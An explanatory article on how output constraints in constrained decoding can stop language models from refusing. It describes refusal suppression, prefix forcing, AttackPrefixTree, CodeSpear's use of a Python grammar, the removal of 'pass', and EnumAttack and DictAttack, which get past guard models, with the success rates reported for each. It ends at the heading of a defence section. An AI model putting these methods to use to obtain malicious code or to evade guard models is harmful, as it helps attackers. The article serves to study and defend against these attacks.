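# Output constraints as attack and defence: how callers can exclude a language model's refusals, and how models can stay safe

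## How a caller can limit what a language model says

An output constraint is a rule, set by the caller of a language model, that limits which texts the model may produce. The caller is usually a developer whose program sends the model a request and uses the reply. The rule might require valid Python, one of two words, or a record with a name in one field and a date in another. OpenAI and Anthropic offer such constraints with their hosted models, as does the free software for running models on one's own machine. The software running the model enforces the rule while the text is being written, so the model never produces a text that breaks it.

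The allowed set of an output constraint is all the texts that satisfy it. Developers care about which texts the set contains, but the texts it excludes matter just as much for safety. For example, if the output must be valid Python, the allowed set excludes the sentence "I can't help with that", so a model that would decline a dangerous request in plain English cannot do so. Its output then depends on how language models generate text and at what point the software enforces the constraint.

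### Tokens, refusals and jailbreaks

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word, or a bracket. Its vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens or more. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A separate and much simpler program, the decoder, then picks one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This process repeats on the longer text until the decoder picks a special token that marks the end.

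The model outputs probabilities, and the decoder uses them to produce the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Almost any text has some probability of following almost any prompt, though usually a tiny one.

Safety training moves that probability around. Developers may show the model good answers to copy, or train it on pairs of answers of which one is better, or reward good answers through reinforcement learning. For harmful requests they usually train towards a refusal, an answer in which the model openly declines. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, write the goal as

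$$\Pr_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid p)}\left(y \in R\right) \approx 1$$

where *p* is a malicious prompt, *y* is the model's answer and *R* is the set of refusals. The formula covers refusals and nothing else. It leaves open how the small remainder should divide between harmless answers and harmful ones.

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce content that its developers trained it to withhold. Zhang, Lu and Li sort jailbreaks by where the attacker intervenes. Many change the prompt, for instance by using a second model to keep rewording the request based on the replies. Others change the model itself, since further training on harmful examples can weaken its refusals. The rest interfere with the choice of tokens. Output constraints belong to this last group, but are unusual because the interference is a documented product feature.

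### Why developers want fixed formats

Ordinary programs handle loosely formatted input badly. In its documentation for a November 2025 test version of the feature, Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs the number of passengers as an integer. A model might supply the word "two", or the digit in quotation marks, and either can stop the program.

Models don't always produce the format a developer asks for. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports how often models matched complicated formats written in JSON, a common notation for data with named fields inside braces. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored less than 40%. A newer model, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which OpenAI trained to understand such formats, scored 93%, and adding a hard constraint raised this to 100%. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, but 93% was not good enough, because a program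 that makes ten such calls in a row would finish without a format error only about half the time.

Some formats also do not fit into a prompt. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a task in which the model extracts facts from a text and may name only entities from a list of 2.7 million in the Wikidata database. A few examples in a prompt cannot convey this list, but a formal constraint can contain it.

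### Four kinds of constraint

Callers can usually choose among several kinds of constraint. The documentation for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, gives a harmless example of each main kind in *Structured Outputs*. The table ranks these kinds from least to most expressive.

| Constraint | What the caller writes | Example | Beyond its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option list | Every permitted answer, in full | "positive" or "negative" | Any set of texts without a limit on length |
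| Regular expression | A pattern of characters, with repetition | An email address that ends in .com | Brackets nested to any depth |
| JSON schema | Field names and the type of each value | A car's brand, model and body type | Anything that is not JSON |
| Context-free grammar | Rules that can refer to one another and to themselves | A simplified database query | Whether a name in the text refers to anything |

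A grammar here is a formal set of rules that defines which strings are valid. Context-free grammars can describe more than regular expressions can because their checkers have more memory. To check text against a regular expression, a machine needs only a fixed number of states. It reads the text from left to right and stores only its current state, so it cannot track brackets nested to unlimited depth. A checker for context-free grammars also has a stack, a pile of stored items that it can add to at each opening bracket and remove from at each closing bracket.

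A long enough regular expression can enforce a JSON schema whose fields nest only to a fixed depth. A recursive schema, in which an item may contain further items of its own kind, needs a context-free grammar, which is parsed with a stack. OpenAI built its feature on context-free grammars to support recursive schemas, and gave the example of a web page whose elements can hold other elements. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the current documentation for the Claude models, lists recursive schemas as unsupported.

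An expressive constraint format can still be used to allow very few outputs. vLLM's sample grammar for database queries allows only 16 queries, built from two column names, two table names and two numbers. The accompanying sample prompt asks for the username and email from the users table, but none of the 16 queries contains those words. So the model can neither do what the prompt asks nor object, and will produce one of the 16 queries instead.

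Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that even a context-free grammar, if fixed, accepts any well-formed name where a query mentions a column, whether or not the database has that column. In one of their tests, which left the column name unconstrained, all 90 generated queries named a column that did not exist. They solve this by rebuilding the grammar as the model generates text, so that it allows only names that exist at that point, which is a finer constraint than any in the table.

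But a caller needs none of this power to exclude a refusal. The option list with "positive" and "negative" is enough, because it leaves no room for ordinary language. An elaborate JSON schema may still allow a refusal, because the model can write one in a field that accepts free text. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, suggests telling the model to return a specific sentence when the input does not suit the task.

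### Constrained decoding, step by step

Constrained decoding enforces a constraint during generation by giving zero probability to every token that would break it. For example, a small schema from OpenAI requires a single field called "value" that contains a number.

Before the model writes anything, the software converts the schema into a grammar and prepares it for fast lookup. In 2024 this took under ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complicated one. As the model generates text, a parser recomputes the list of valid next tokens at every step, because the list changes with each token. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start but not after the first three letters of "value".

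Write *G* for the grammar, *L(G)* for its allowed set, *V* for the vocabulary and *y*<sub>&lt;t</sub> for the text before step *t*. A token is valid if at least one continuation still leads to a complete text in the allowed set:

$$V_G(y_{<t}) = \{\, v \in V : \text{some completion of } (y_{<t}, v) \text{ lies in } L(G) \,\}$$

The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking. The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the decoder divides each of them by their sum, which is called renormalising:

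$$P_G(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(y_t \mid p, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}(y_t \in V_G(y_{<t}))}{\sum_{v \in V_G(y_{<t})} P(v \mid p, y_{<t})}$$

The symbol **1** equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise. *P* on the right-hand side is the model with its ordinary weights. The constraint also applies to the end token, which is available only when the text so far is a complete member of the allowed set.

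Masking tokens is a small operation in software. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, write it as adding zero to the model's scores for valid tokens and minus infinity to the rest, before the softmax. They also prove that two grammars that describe the same strings give the same mask at every step. The way a grammar is written can greatly affect processing speed, but only the set of strings the rules allow affects the output.

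Enforcing a grammar is hard because a model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) illustrates this with a toy language of two symbols, B (an *a* followed by one or more *b*'s) and C (an *a* followed by one or more *c*'s), which must alternate, starting with B. If the model's vocabulary contains the token "aba", that token completes a B and begins the next symbol, which must be a C. The software must then mask "b" and permit "c", although only the first letter of the C has been generated. Earlier tools either spent more than a second on each token or needed over half an hour to prepare a grammar. Park and colleagues' method cut the preparation time by a factor of almost 18 and kept the time per token between 5 and 32 milliseconds. These speeds make it practical to accept a new constraint with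 each request.

Any text that reaches its end token in this way belongs to the allowed set, but its content may be wrong, and the model may never reach an end token. For example, OpenAI's JSON mode requires valid JSON without fixing the fields. OpenAI's guide warns that if the prompt does not also ask for JSON, the model may produce whitespace, which the constraint allows, until it hits the length limit. Products can also fall slightly short of the theory. Anthropic notes that an answer from an option list inside a schema may come back with different capitalization.

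A constraint can apply to only part of what a model writes. In the 2025 test version, Anthropic applied the grammar to Claude's direct output but not to its preliminary reasoning. A model could therefore reason about a request in plain English and recognise it as harmful, yet be unable to use plain English in its final answer.

### What happens to the probability of a refusal

Suppose someone asks a model for a harmful program, and the model gives 90% of its probability to refusals, 8% to harmless code and 2% to code that does what the person asked. Without a constraint, one answer in fifty is harmful.

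Now the caller allows only code. The refusals drop out and the remaining 10% has to fill the whole space:

$$\frac{2}{8 + 2} = 20\%$$

The share of harmful answers has risen tenfold, to one in five, although the model and the prompt are unchanged. Harmless code is still four times as likely as harmful code.

When a constraint excludes refusals, the share of harmful output depends only on how the model divides its probability among the texts that remain. Suppose two models both refuse 99% of the time. The first writes harmless code 0.9% of the time and harmful code 0.1% of the time, and the second does the reverse. An ordinary safety test, which counts refusals, would score them the same. Under a code-only constraint, however, the first writes harmful code 10% of the time and the second 90%. Standard safety training targets the refusal rate and gives developers little reason to examine how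 the remaining probability is divided.

Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, describe the same problem in a harmless setting. In their illustration, a model puts most of its probability on words that the grammar rules out, such as "great" and "huge". The remaining words differ only slightly in probability, so the decoder takes "real" and the output becomes "real disaster" when "major success" was correct. They observe that renormalising can give a text a high probability even though the model gave every step towards it a low one. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a current guide for developers, warns of a related problem: under an ill-fitting grammar, models may produce long, repetitive text that is valid but makes no sense. A safety-trained model that faces a harmful request under a code-only constraint is also in a situation that its training did little to prepare it for. This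 does not by itself make the output harmful, but the model's behaviour under such constraints needs a separate check.

### Masking is not the same as conditioning

The 20% figure comes from treating each complete answer as a single choice, removing the answers the caller forbids, and rescaling the model's probabilities for the rest. Statisticians call this conditioning on the allowed set. A real decoder removes options and rescales one token at a time, which can give a very different result.

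*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this with strings of five bits. The model picks 0 or 1 with equal probability at every step, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely under the model, so conditioning on the grammar gives each a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

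At the first bit, both 0 and 1 can still lead to an allowed string, so the mask removes neither and the decoder picks 0 half the time. After a 0, the only allowed string is 00000, so the mask forces four more zeros. The decoder therefore outputs 00000 with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 allowed strings with probability 1/32.

The mask checks whether a token *can* lead to an allowed text and ignores how likely the model was to get there. After an initial 1, the unconstrained model would certainly have stayed within the allowed set. After an initial 0, it would have done so one time in 16. Conditioning takes this into account by weighting each token with its prospects:

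$$P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, G) \;\propto\; P(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times P(\text{the finished text lies in } L(G) \mid y_{<t}, y_t)$$

For the first bit, the weights are 1/2 × 1/16 for 0 and 1/2 × 1 for 1. Their ratio is 1 to 16, so the probability of 0 is again 1/17. To compute the last factor exactly, the software would have to add up the probabilities of all valid continuations, and for a real language model there are far too many.

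A second example, from Alpay and Senturk, has unequal odds. The allowed set consists of two strings, "a" and "ba". The model begins with "b" 40% of the time but then continues with the required "a" only 1% of the time. Masking produces "ba" 40% of the time, while conditioning produces it about 6% of the time and raises the share of "a" from 60% to about 94%. Masking thus inflates the probability of strings whose opening is likely but rarely continues into an allowed string, at the expense of other allowed strings.

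Masking's effect on safety depends on whether the texts it makes more likely are harmful. If 00000 were the only harmful string among the 17, masking would raise the share of harmful outputs from 6% to 50%. If it were the only harmless one, masking would lower that share from 94% to 50%.

Refusals can supply this kind of opening, because they often start with "I", which is also a legal variable name in Python. In the earlier example, the model gives 90% refusals, 8% harmless code and 2% harmful code. If every refusal starts with a token that can also start a program, the mask removes nothing at the first step, and the refusals' 90% goes to programs that begin with that token. If all the harmless programs and none of the harmful ones begin with it, the decoder produces harmless code 98% of the time and harmful code 2% of the time. If only the harmful programs begin with it, the harmful share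 is 92%. Conditioning gives a harmful share of 20% in both cases.

With these numbers, 2% and 92% are also the lowest and highest possible probabilities of harmful code under the constraint. Renormalising divides by a sum that is never greater than one, so it cannot lower the probability of an allowed text. Harmful code therefore keeps at least its original 2%, and harmless code at least its original 8%. The model's probabilities for complete answers do not determine where the harmful share falls between those limits, so finding it requires running the constrained decoder.

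Several methods bring masking closer to conditioning. Özgü and colleagues train a small add-on that estimates, for each candidate token, the chance of a valid ending. On average, it cut the statistical distance from the conditional distribution by a factor of four to five compared with plain masking, and it took at most a quarter longer. Methods based on repeated sampling ran up to 20 times slower than masking. This work is meant to improve output, and as a safety measure it would help in some cases and hurt in others, because a perfect correction would lower the 92% to 20% but also raise the 2% to 20%.

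### Hard and soft constraints

Masking is a hard constraint because the decoder enforces it whatever probabilities the model assigns. A soft constraint is an instruction, such as a line in the prompt that asks for only Python. Zhang, Xu and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the model can still produce unwanted text. Prompts and extra training make such text less likely, while masking makes it impossible.

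A model can ignore a soft constraint, such as an instruction to reply only in Python. If it replies in English to an ordinary request, the developer sees a bug. If it replies in English to refuse a request for a harmful program, it is doing what its safety training taught it to do. A hard constraint prevents both the bug and the refusal.

Real systems combine hard constraints, which mask tokens, with soft ones, which instruct the model. When a caller sends a schema to Anthropic, the service masks tokens and also adds a description of the format to the model's instructions. vLLM's documentation recommends describing the schema in the prompt as well, because this often improves the results considerably. Both kinds of constraint can also apply to different parts of one schema. Anthropic's masking cannot enforce a minimum value for a number, so most of the company's helper programs move that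 rule from the schema into the field's description, where the model reads it as advice. Some of these programs also check the finished answer against the original rule.

A schema is not always binding. In one of OpenAI's interfaces, if the caller does not specify whether a function's schema should be strict and the service cannot convert the schema to a supported form, the service falls back to best effort: it asks the model to follow the schema but does not enforce it.

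### Who controls the decoder

In a hosted service, callers reach the model over the internet and the provider runs the decoder on its own computers, so callers can constrain the output only in the ways the provider offers. In 2023, a provider might offer none. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that its method could not be used with services such as OpenAI's, because they gave callers no access to the token probabilities. OpenAI began accepting JSON schemas as hard constraints in August 2024. It now also lets callers write their own context-free grammar or regular expression for the text a model passes to a tool, and its guide shows this with GPT-6 Astra.

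Providers limit the schemas they accept. OpenAI allows up to 5,000 fields in a schema and ten levels of nesting. Anthropic allows 24 optional fields across a request and stops preparing a schema after 180 seconds. Both companies give performance or technical reasons for their limits, and neither set would stop a caller from choosing a format without room for a refusal. An ordinary programming-language grammar is enough for the attack that Zhang, Lu and Li report. But a provider that runs the decoder can also inspect the constraint or the finished answer, and it can keep a refusal available outside the caller's format, which both companies say they do.

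By contrast, anyone who downloads a model's weights controls the decoder. They can run the model with software such as vLLM, whose server supports all four kinds of constraint by default, and they can decide what the decoder masks and switch off any built-in checks. The model's developer has no control over how it is run and usually won't know. Zhang, Lu and Li therefore base their defence on the assumption that whatever keeps such a model safe under a constraint must be in the weights before anyone downloads them.

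## Attacks that exclude the refusal

An early attack on refusals used only instructions. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) sent GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 harmful requests with rules that forbade apologies, disclaimers and several words common in refusals, a method they called refusal suppression. They took the 32 requests from material that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models, and labelled every answer by hand.

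With the rules, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 25% of the requests (eight), up from 3% without them. Claude went from zero to 16% (five). These counts are small, but a control makes the result more convincing. When the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, neither model answered any request. The effect therefore came from what the rules excluded, not from the extra text in the prompt.

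Wei and colleagues trace this to a conflict in training. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and refusing in the usual way would break these instructions. The instructions make the usual opening words of a refusal less likely. Once the model has begun an answer in some other way, it is far more likely to continue than to switch abruptly to refusing. A second weakness they describe is that safety training covers fewer situations than the general training before it. Their examples include unusual output formats such as JSON.

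The rules were a soft constraint, and both models could ignore them. GPT-4 still refused 72% of the requests and Claude 84%.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Say No*, attacked the probability of a refusal more directly. Their algorithm searches for a string of characters to add to the request. It scores each candidate string by a loss, which it tries to make small:

$$L = L_{\text{affirmative}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{refusal}}$$

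The first term is small when the model is likely to begin by agreeing. The second adds a penalty of −log(1 − *q*) for each token in a list of refusal phrases, where *q* is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is about 2.3 for a token with a probability of 90% and about 0.01 for one with a probability of 1%. The number α is the weight of the second term.

They targeted refusals because refusals are "typically more constrained and predictable" than harmful answers, which vary widely with the request. An attacker can therefore list the refusals without knowing what a harmful answer would contain. Every attack in this section that works by exclusion depends on this difference.

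An attack can prevent a refusal without producing a harmful answer. In some of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the model agreed to help and then changed the subject, or repeated the wording of the request over and over. A test that only searches for refusal phrases would count both kinds of response as successful attacks.

### Safety training and the first few tokens

Small changes at the start of an answer can have large effects because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

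They then took the versions of these models without safety training and forced their answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. These models could already finish a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect just by making the first words likely.

To check whether it does, the researchers measured how far the trained and untrained models differ at each position in a harmful answer. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

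$$D_k = \sum_{v \in V} P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid p, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{trained}}(v \mid p, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{untrained}}(v \mid p, y_{<k})}$$

Here *y*<sub>&lt;k</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before position *k*. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after them, where the safety-trained model predicted the next token much as the model without safety training did.

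An extreme case shows why ordinary tests miss this. Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the model is still certain to complete the answer once that token is there. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these two probabilities, which is zero, so the model looks safe. But if anything else supplies the first token, the model completes the harmful answer every time.

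Training encourages this pattern. People who write example answers don't naturally write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards or penalises the model's own answers. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal produces almost no harmful openings, so it gets almost no practice recovering from them.

Qi and colleagues tested the weakness by starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first tokens of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. With five such tokens, 42.1% of the outputs were harmful, and with 40 tokens, 57.0%. The researchers then trained the model further on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and switches to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. The rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%.

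That training lets the model return to a refusal in ordinary language. A grammar that allows only code excludes this refusal at every position, so the training offers no obvious protection against such a grammar. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, made the broader point in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper safety training is necessary but not sufficient for more robust defences.

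Newer work finds the same pattern. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a widely used method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Introducing the training data in stages suppressed unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, on average across three models. Models do seem to have information about the harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that their internal states distinguish harmful from harmless text more clearly as a harmful answer gets longer. This signal is weak at the tokens of the answer itself and strong only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, which were inserted partway through the answer.

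### Excluding refusals and forcing text

A caller can use an output constraint to attack a model, either by excluding refusals from the allowed outputs or by forcing particular text into the answer.

Exclusion means that the allowed set and the set of refusals have no member in common:

$$R \cap L(G) = \emptyset$$

The model then cannot refuse, but it still chooses among all the texts that remain, some of which may be harmless.

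Forcing means that the constraint leaves only one valid token *v* at some position. Renormalising divides that token's probability by itself:

$$P_G(v \mid p, y_{<t}) = \frac{P(v \mid p, y_{<t})}{P(v \mid p, y_{<t})} = 1$$

When a constraint allows only one token, the decoder writes it even if the model gave it a probability of one in a million. A constraint can force a whole sentence in this way, and the model then continues from that sentence as it would from any other text. The attacker wrote the forced sentence, so only the model's continuation can give them new information.

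Forcing exploits shallow safety training, as in the experiments with harmful openings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks*, found that enforcing a simple, readable opening on the output succeeded much more often than adding text to the end of the prompt or asking the model to begin in a certain way. Exclusion can also defeat a model whose safety training reaches deep into the answer, if the only safe behaviour it learned is to refuse in words.

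*When Choices Become Risks* (2026) studied multiple-choice questions that excluded refusal by making every option a plausible but unsafe answer. This format weakened refusals. Letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering helped only partly in some settings and gave little protection where the attack nearly always succeeded. The paper recommends that systems include an option to refuse or to pass the case to a person.

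### AttackPrefixTree: excluding refusals one after another

A hard constraint that excludes one refusal may leave others possible. *Exploiting Prefix-Tree in Structured Output Interfaces for Enhancing Jailbreak Attacking* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, February 2025) describes AttackPrefixTree, which deals with this by automatically and repeatedly tightening the constraint, that is, revising it to exclude the harmless answers the model has just given.

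The attack sends a harmful request and uses a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify the beginning of the reply. If the classifier finds this opening harmless, the attack adds it to a list of forbidden openings and queries the model again. If the classifier finds it harmful, the attack keeps the text and extends it. The attempts form a tree whose branches end at refusals, and once the tree is complete, the attack selects the branch that the classifier rates most harmful. The attacker doesn't have to know the model's refusals in advance, because the attack collects them from the replies.

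Li and colleagues tested AttackPrefixTree on five open models from the Llama 2, Mistral and first Qwen families. Their main measure was the attack success rate, the share of malicious requests for which another model judged the output harmful. The rate averaged at least 96% on the AdvBench and JailbreakBench collections and 72% on HarmBench. JailMine, an earlier attack that directly changes the scores behind the token probabilities, came within two or three percentage points of these averages. AttackPrefixTree was novel in the access it required, because it works through a feature that providers offer to their customers.

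The attack succeeded every time against two small reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family when it constrained their preliminary reasoning. Its success rate fell to between 35% and 44% when it constrained only the final answer. The lower rate is relevant to hosted services because Anthropic's 2025 test version applied the caller's grammar only to the final answer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, dispute that AttackPrefixTree works. The published attack uses negative lookahead, a feature of regular expressions that specifies what text must not come next. They write that two common decoding programs, Outlines and XGrammar, do not support this feature, which makes the attack "non-functional in practice". Li and colleagues, however, report that they ran it with vLLM and Outlines. They also report that the software slowed down as they added exclusions,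 became intolerably slow beyond 30, and sometimes timed out.

Both statements could be true of different versions or settings. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) cites a comparison of six decoding programs on ten thousand real JSON schemas, which found that their support for individual features varied substantially. In theory, callers can do without the missing notation, because for any finite list of forbidden openings, some ordinary regular expression accepts exactly the texts that avoid them, though that expression may be long.

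Zhang, Lu and Li ran AttackPrefixTree as a comparison for their own attack, which is the closest thing to an independent test of it. On five newer models run locally, its success rate averages 30%, compared with 55% for the same requests without an attack. On five newer hosted models, it reached 27.7%, compared with 22.0% without an attack. The requests were for malicious code, unlike those in the original tests, so these results neither confirm nor refute the rates of 96% and above. However, excluding one opening after another seems to be a poor way to obtain working programs.

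### CodeSpear: an ordinary grammar as the attack

In CodeSpear, an attack that Zhang, Lu and Li published in June 2026, the attacker sends a request for malicious code through the provider's normal interface and attaches a standard grammar for a programming language. The grammar contains nothing harmful. The attacker doesn't reword the request and needs no list of refusals.

The researchers used Python for the main tests, with 182 requests from RMCBench and 320 from MalwareBench. They removed requests that already contained a jailbreak, so that any change would come from the grammar. A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated the outputs to measure the attack success rate and the malicious rate, which is the share of malicious requests for which the generated code does what was asked. The researchers ran everything three times and averaged the results.

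The table gives each model's average over the two collections, in per cent.

| Model | Attack success: no constraint | Attack success: Python grammar | Malicious rate: no constraint | Malicious rate: Python grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 28 | 83 | 22 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 61 | 92 | 43 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72 | 84 | 44 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 59 | 83 | 40 | 61 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54 | 67 | 35 | 33 |
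| **Local average** | **54.9** | **81.8** | **36.6** | **54.6** |
| GPT-5 | 32 | 53 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 | 53 | 14 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13 | 65 | 7 | 27 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20 | 82 | 8 | 45 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20 | 83 | 10 | 50 |
| **Hosted average** | **22.0** | **67.4** | **11.0** | **36.6** |

The attack success rate rose for every model. It had less room to rise for the local models, which already gave harmful output for more than half of the requests. The hosted models refused much more often, and the grammar tripled both of their averages.

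The grammar also changed which of the five hosted models were safest. Without a constraint, GPT-OSS-120B was the safest and GPT-5 the least safe. Under the grammar, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini were the safest, and GPT-OSS-120B went from 13% to 65%. As in the example of the two imaginary models that both refuse 99% of requests, a model's refusal rate does not predict how it behaves once refusals are impossible.

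Python's ordinary grammar excludes the kind of refusal that developers train models to give, and this was enough for the attack to succeed on most of these models. A model could in principle still decline inside a program, since the syntax allows comments and quoted text.

CodeSpear did better on average than the other attacks tested. It raised the success rate by 27 points on local models and 45 on hosted ones, while the strongest of the others, which disguises a request for malicious code as a note about changes to a program, raised it by 16 and 18. On RMCBench, however, the disguised requests worked slightly better against GPT-OSS-120B. The choice of programming language made little difference to the general result, and CodeSpear's success rate against Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exceeded 70% with grammars for Python, C++ and Java.

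The exact percentages depend on the judge. Zhang, Lu and Li rated 100 randomly chosen responses themselves and agreed with the judge on 87% of the attack success labels and 85% of the malicious rate labels. Errors of that size could shift individual figures by several points but could hardly explain a rise from 22% to 67%.

### When the harmless answer is always the same

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini resisted these attacks better than the other models, partly because they often responded to a malicious request and a Python grammar with *pass*, a valid Python statement that does nothing. However, *pass* is a single word that a caller can forbid.

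Excluding the empty statement from an otherwise standard grammar raised GPT-5's attack success rate on RMCBench from 55.5% to 70.3%, and GPT-5-mini's from 53.5% to 63.8%. The malicious rate also rose, from 44.0% to 53.7% for GPT-5 and from 39.6% to 44.6% for GPT-5-mini. On MalwareBench it rose by three to four percentage points for both models.

This was a single round of tightening the grammar by hand. Removing the empty statement barely limited the attacker, since malicious programs rarely need it. A harmless answer is harder to remove if it shares its structure with the code the attacker wants, which is why the same team's defence, CodeShield, trains models to produce varied harmless programs. About 30% of GPT-5's outputs remained harmless even under the tighter grammar, so the model could produce harmless output without the empty statement.

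### The constrained decoding attacks of CCS 2026

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues relied mainly on forcing. They call the whole class "constrained decoding attacks" and tested two of them on 13 models. They told OpenAI and Google about their findings in early 2025 and presented them in November 2026 at CCS, a leading computer security conference.

The first, EnumAttack, uses the schema to force the harmful request and an agreeable opening into the model's output, then lets the model continue freely. On AdvBench it succeeded in 95.8% to 100% of cases across nine models, while the same requests sent directly to GPT-4o succeeded 1.2% of the time. The harmful text is visible in the schema, so a program that inspects schemas catches most of these attempts. The second attack, DictAttack, splits the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither looks harmful alone. It still succeeded in 75.8%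 of cases on GPT-4o when a guard model read both.

Without a guard, DictAttack's average success rate over five collections of requests ranged from 94.3% to 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. In the CodeSpear tests, the rates were 53% for GPT-5 and 65% for GPT-OSS-120B. This gap alone does not show that forcing is the stronger method, because the two teams used different requests and different judges. The CCS team left out Anthropic's models because Anthropic's interface did not yet accept JSON schemas as hard constraints. The interface has accepted them since November 2025, but the paper does not show how Claude would fare.

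The team also measured how the attack changed token probabilities in one open model, Phi-3.5-MoE. They sorted the likely first tokens of its answer into refusals, safe continuations and harmful continuations, and strengthened the attack step by step. Asked directly, the model refused with a probability close to 100%. Requiring JSON cut that roughly in half. Once the schema forced harmful text into the answer, direct refusals disappeared, but safe tokens remained very likely. Harmful tokens became the most likely only after the researchers added further instructions. When the context also contained harmful text from a weaker model, the five most likely tokens were all harmful.

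The probability thus moved from refusals to safe tokens and only then to harmful ones. In this case study of a single model, losing the refusal did not immediately make the model harmful. Much of the probability was still on safe text, and the attackers needed extra steps to remove that too. GPT-5's empty statements are another example of this middle stage. The two MiniMax models, at 82% and 83% under an ordinary Python grammar, seem to have had very few safe alternatives to refusing.

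### Do constraints spoil the harmful answer?

A constraint might make a harmful answer more likely but less useful to the attacker. Dividing CodeSpear's malicious rate by its attack success rate tests this, because it gives roughly the share of harmful outputs that did what the attacker asked. This share was 67% with or without the grammar for the local models. For the hosted models, it was 50% without the grammar and 54% with it.

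The hosted average combines a fall in the share from 88% to 68% on RMCBench with a rise from 12% to 40% on MalwareBench. The initial share on MalwareBench may have been so low because an unconstrained answer can be harmful without containing a finished program. LLaMA3-8B is the clearest case of lost quality, since its attack success rate rose by 12 points while its malicious rate fell by two. Both rates rose for the other nine models, so the attacker obtained more of the requested programs in total. The judge read the code but did not run it.

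Other attacks damage the output more. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, produced harmful output about as often as no attack on the local models, and only 31% of that output did what the attacker wanted. Zhang, Lu and Li suggest that writing malicious code depends heavily on a model's skill, which roundabout prompts impair, whereas developers built grammar constraints to help models write valid code.

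The CCS paper reports near-perfect quality for DictAttack on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.10 for PAIR. The score is

$$\text{attack success rate} \times \frac{\text{convincing} + \text{specific}}{2}$$

where a judge model rates how convincing and how specific the answers are, each from zero to one. A score of 0.98 requires both frequent success and good answers. A low score is ambiguous, because PAIR's answers may have been poor or merely rare. DictAttack itself demands some skill from its target. GPT-4o-mini sometimes failed to work out the request, and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with no added defence produced harmful output only 24% of the time.

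Results on harmless tasks support the same conclusion. In *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026), models that had to produce JSON to a given schema did better with a general JSON grammar than with no constraint, and better still with a grammar built from the schema. The large losses come from formats that leave no room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on hard maths problems. The service's JSON mode lowered the model's accuracy by about nine percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Forcing it to answer through a function call lowered accuracy by 50 points, to 10%, because the model filled in the function's arguments without any working.

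An attacker who wants a difficult program therefore has an incentive to let the model reason before the constraint applies. But in the DeepSeek-R1 tests, leaving the reasoning unconstrained also lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to around 40%.

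## Training models to answer harmlessly in any format

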